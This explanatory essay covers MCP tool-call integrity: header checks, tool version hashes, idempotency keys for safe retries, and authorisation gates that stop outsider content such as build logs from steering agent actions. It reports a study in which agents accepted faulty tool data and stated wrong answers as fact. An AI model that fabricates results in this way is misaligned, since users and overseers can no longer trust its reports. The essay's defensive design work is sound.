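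Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls over the web carry the tool's name in both a header and the message body. The protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires any server that reads the body to reject a call if the two copies differ. This check protects only the fields that appear in both places. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, also warns that the check is meaningful only for requests that use the July revision. The specification therefore advises gateways that enforce policy on these headers to reject older requests, which shuts out harnesses that haven't upgraded.

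When a call can't arrive intact by any route, the safest response is to refuse it, as INTACT does with certain shell commands. Under MCP, a harness that connects over the web must drop any tool whose definition contains an invalid header setting, but it can keep the server's other tools.

### Naming the tool that the model read about

Formation-consistent dispatch ties a call to an exact version of a tool but needs a gateway and signed credentials. A simpler proposal, SEP-1766, would require MCP servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a project that already implements the idea, listed the proposal as open on 1 May. The tool definition in the July revision has no field for a version or a hash.

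A harness can compute its own digest from the definition it receives. Like any comparison of definitions, this would miss a change made only to the code, as in DBHub. It would also flag every corrected typo, as the strictest rule in the *SchemaCaps* survey does.

Two features of the July revision make the missing version more important. Tool lists now come with a suggested lifetime (five minutes in the specification's example) during which a harness can reuse its stored copy. Servers should also identify themselves in each result, but the result arrives only after the action has run.

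Recovering from mismatched headers carries a further risk. If a server rejects a call because required headers are missing or wrong, the harness should fetch the current tool list, correct the headers and retry the original request. The arguments don't go back to the model, so if the updated list also changed a default, they will run under a definition the model was never given. A more cautious design would return the call to the model whenever anything besides the headers had changed.

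### Results that belong to a call

Each MCP request has an identifier, which the response repeats. Over the web, each request also has its own response stream, so a harness can easily match a result to its request. But each identifier belongs to a single attempt, so two attempts at the same action have different identifiers.

If a harness sends a payment as request 7 and the connection breaks, the response is lost because the July revision removed the ability to resume a broken stream. Read literally, *Key Changes* requires the harness to send the request again with a new identifier, say 8, even when the first payment may have gone through. The wording may be meant only to specify how a retry should look, but it makes no exception for actions that are unsafe to repeat.

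Giving up on a slow call causes a similar problem. When the harness closes the stream, the server must treat the request as cancelled and should stop work as soon as practical. It must not send further messages about that request, even if the payment had already gone through. An optional extension for long tasks can avoid this by giving the harness a handle for checking progress later.

### Reporting that nobody knows

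*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests a wrapper that deals with uncertainty before the result reaches the model. After an ambiguous response, the wrapper waits and checks the state of the service. The check returns true, false or unknown:

- **True:** the wrapper reports success.
- **False:** it repeats the call with the same idempotency key.
- **Unknown:** it checks again if it has attempts left, and otherwise reports failure.

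In 300 simulated runs with one model and two tasks, the wrapper reduced duplicate actions while success rates stayed similar. The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the baseline agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out keys.

The wrapper also doesn't tell the model whether an action failed or its outcome is unknown, although it was built to distinguish the two. It can report an action as failed when the action succeeded but isn't visible yet, and the model may then start the whole action again. Reporting the outcome as "unknown" would avoid this, though someone would still have to find out what happened.

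Models need such warnings because they often accept bad tool results. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected nine kinds of fault into tools that worked with real files, databases and a local web server. Across 2,100 runs, four agents recovered correctly 19% to 68% of the time and stated a wrong answer as fact 6% to 26% of the time. Typically, the agent accepted the faulty data as soon as it arrived and based its answer on it.

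A monitor that checked structured tool outputs and sent the agent feedback on what to correct raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. These gains depend on detecting the fault as well as reporting it, so a label such as "unknown" would help only where the harness can detect uncertainty.

### Making repeats safe

Liu and colleagues give a precise rule for when an agent may repeat a call after a timeout:

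```
retry is justified if
    the service guarantees that this key takes effect only once
or
    in every situation consistent with the evidence,
    the first attempt has ended and had no effect
```

Suppose a payment times out and a lookup finds no record of it. The number of payments that result depends on what happened to the first request:

| Next step | First request never ran | Still running | Done, but not yet visible |
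|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave it unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only reusing the original key results in one payment in every case. This works for as long as the service stores the key, which is 24 hours in this simulated contract.

Protection against duplicate requests also depends on how the software constructs the key. *Verified Tool Calls* computes it from the agent, the action, the action's content and a time period. If an agent intends to make two identical payments within one period, the service could merge them. If the agent starts the same action again in the next period, the key changes, so the service can't use it to recognize the new request as a duplicate. The harness can avoid both problems by storing a key for each intended action and reusing it whenever it retries that action.

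Li tested a wrapper, called a guard, that combines several of these ideas. It attaches keys where a service accepts them and checks before repeating a call. It also tells the model when an outcome is unknown, and it blocks repeats that nobody can verify. These are the shares of runs with a duplicate action, averaged over four models:

| Fault | Ordinary services, no guard | Ordinary services, guard | Every service accepts keys, guard |
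|---|---|---|---|
| Response lost after the action | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Misleading server error | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch interrupted halfway | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Request takes effect late | 61% | 68% | 7% |
| Network delivers it twice | 74% | 74% | 0% |

A guard beside the agent is enough when a lookup can reveal the outcome. Handling late and repeated requests requires changes to the services themselves, which are much more expensive for an organisation that depends on other companies' tools.

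An MCP server can mark a tool as safe to call again, but the mark is only a hint, and tools are assumed unsafe to repeat by default (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). Harnesses must not trust the mark unless they trust the server. The specification's page on tools defines no standard field for an idempotency key.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity

The rules so far protect individual steps. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorisation for agents and named enforcement at the moment of action as one of the two main unresolved gaps. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes a gate at that moment for agents that read material from outsiders, such as issue reports and build logs, and then act with their users' permissions.

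Suppose an agent reads in a build log that a test in a certain file has failed, and it proposes a patch to that file. The gate handles the proposal in six steps:

1. It converts the call into a standard record, the action manifest, which also identifies the account, the state of the repository and the policy version.
2. It checks what influenced each field that affects the action. The log may supply the file path after trusted code has validated it for that field, but the log can't choose the tool or mark the patch as approved.
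3. It works out exactly which files the patch would change and how, and checks that trusted code has authorised that change.
4. It checks for permission to act now, including any limits on retries or timing.
5. It uses up that permission and receives a lease, which allows the recorded action to run.
6. It runs the action through the one route it controls.

Any change to the action after the checks alters the manifest's digest and stops the call. Approval tokens also detect changed arguments, but this gate authorises the effect as well, so in principle it could catch the commit hook that added a scratch file, if the code predicting the effect accounts for hooks.

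The main test used 400 programming tasks:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed safely | 231 |
| Stopped because the proposal didn't parse | 73 |
| Stopped because nothing authorised the effect | 61 |
| Ran, but didn't complete the task | 35 |

No unauthorised action ran. The gate let 266 proposals through, so if the tasks were independent, a true failure rate of about 1% could still have produced this result. A third of the tasks ended before any action, although some of those would probably have failed without the gate too.

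In a separate set of 192 constructed cases, schema checks alone allowed an unauthorised action every time, while the gate allowed none and still admitted the legitimate actions.

The guarantee depends on people writing the policies correctly and blocking every route around the gate. The policies for 24 kinds of action had to classify 149 fields and came with 141 tests. An early audit found 18 problems in them, including actions that relied on approval in ordinary language. The field checks took a fraction of a millisecond with open-weight models. With hosted models, full requests took 9 to 15 seconds in one set of tests because of the additional exchanges.

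### A draft for the IETF

*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) is a single-author informational draft that presents a similar idea. It was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, but it is not a standard and expires on 28 February 2027.

The draft treats a model's tool call as a candidate. A protected service checks the agent, the tool, the destination, the source of the instruction and the current policy, then issues a permission tied to a digest of the call's arguments. Immediately before the tool runs, the dispatcher recomputes the digest, compares it with the one in the permission, uses up the permission and makes the call once. A permission to refund 12.00 therefore can't authorise a refund of 1,200.00. Any other route to the same effect, such as a shell command, must enforce the same checks or be blocked.

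The draft's pseudocode has two gaps that matter in ordinary use. First, it identifies a tool by name, function and address, but not by version. The arguments `{"name": "project-x"}` have the same digest under both GitHub releases, so the rollback would pass unless the operator also updated the policy. Second, as with any single-use permission, a retry under a new permission can still make the same payment twice.

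Das suggests that operators test the design in production, for example by checking that every high-risk call used up a permission and that no second route can complete the same action. The draft doesn't report results from these tests.

### Accepting imperfect calls

Most of these designs reject anything irregular, which goes against the old internet engineering principle "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023, RFC 9413), written for the Internet Architecture Board, argues that some interpretations of this advice damage interoperability over time. It recommends active maintenance, in which people keep updating specifications and software to remove ambiguity.

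Tool calls show how the damage could occur. If a popular harness silently drops fields that a model invents, the model's developer is less likely to notice them. A stricter harness then appears broken when it receives the same calls, and its developers face pressure to drop the fields too. Pi may already be in this position because some Claude models add extra fields to their calls.

The argument for tolerance is that every rejection uses time and tokens. At the 20% error rate in Ronacher's session, a strict harness would average 1.25 calls per edit if retries failed as often as first attempts.

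*Flat Score, Amplified Failures (2026)* includes a session transcript in which the harness returned each of a compressed model's invalid calls with an error and asked for a corrected one. Four repairs took one to three attempts each, and the agent completed the task. *Same Error, Different Recovery (2026)* cites a benchmark in which agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials with faults.

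Rejecting invalid calls is less disruptive when the error messages are good. MCP has adopted a proposal to return invalid arguments as tool execution errors, which the model should see. The specification's example error message includes the rule that a departure date must be in the future and the current date, so the model has what it needs to correct the call.

A harness can also repair an invalid call instead of returning it. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction (2026)* describes a gate that checks each call against its schema and passes invalid ones to a repair step with a fixed budget. If simple fixes fail, a model rewrites the arguments using the error message, and the gate checks the new call before it runs. These attempts stay out of the main conversation, so the agent doesn't have to read the errors, but anyone who has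 only that conversation can't see the repair.

A repair is safe if it can't change the action. Ignoring an extra space between two fields is safe, but dropping `"requireUnique": true` might not be. The model may have meant the edit to stop if the old text appears twice, and a harness that ignores the field and edits the first match could change the wrong passage.

Strict parsing is therefore the better default for calls that change something, while tolerant parsing is reasonable where a call has only one possible interpretation. Any repair should happen before the policy layer decides, so that the approved call is the one that runs, and the log should keep both the original and the repaired call. Where the provider supports constrained decoding, the choice matters much less because malformed calls are rare.
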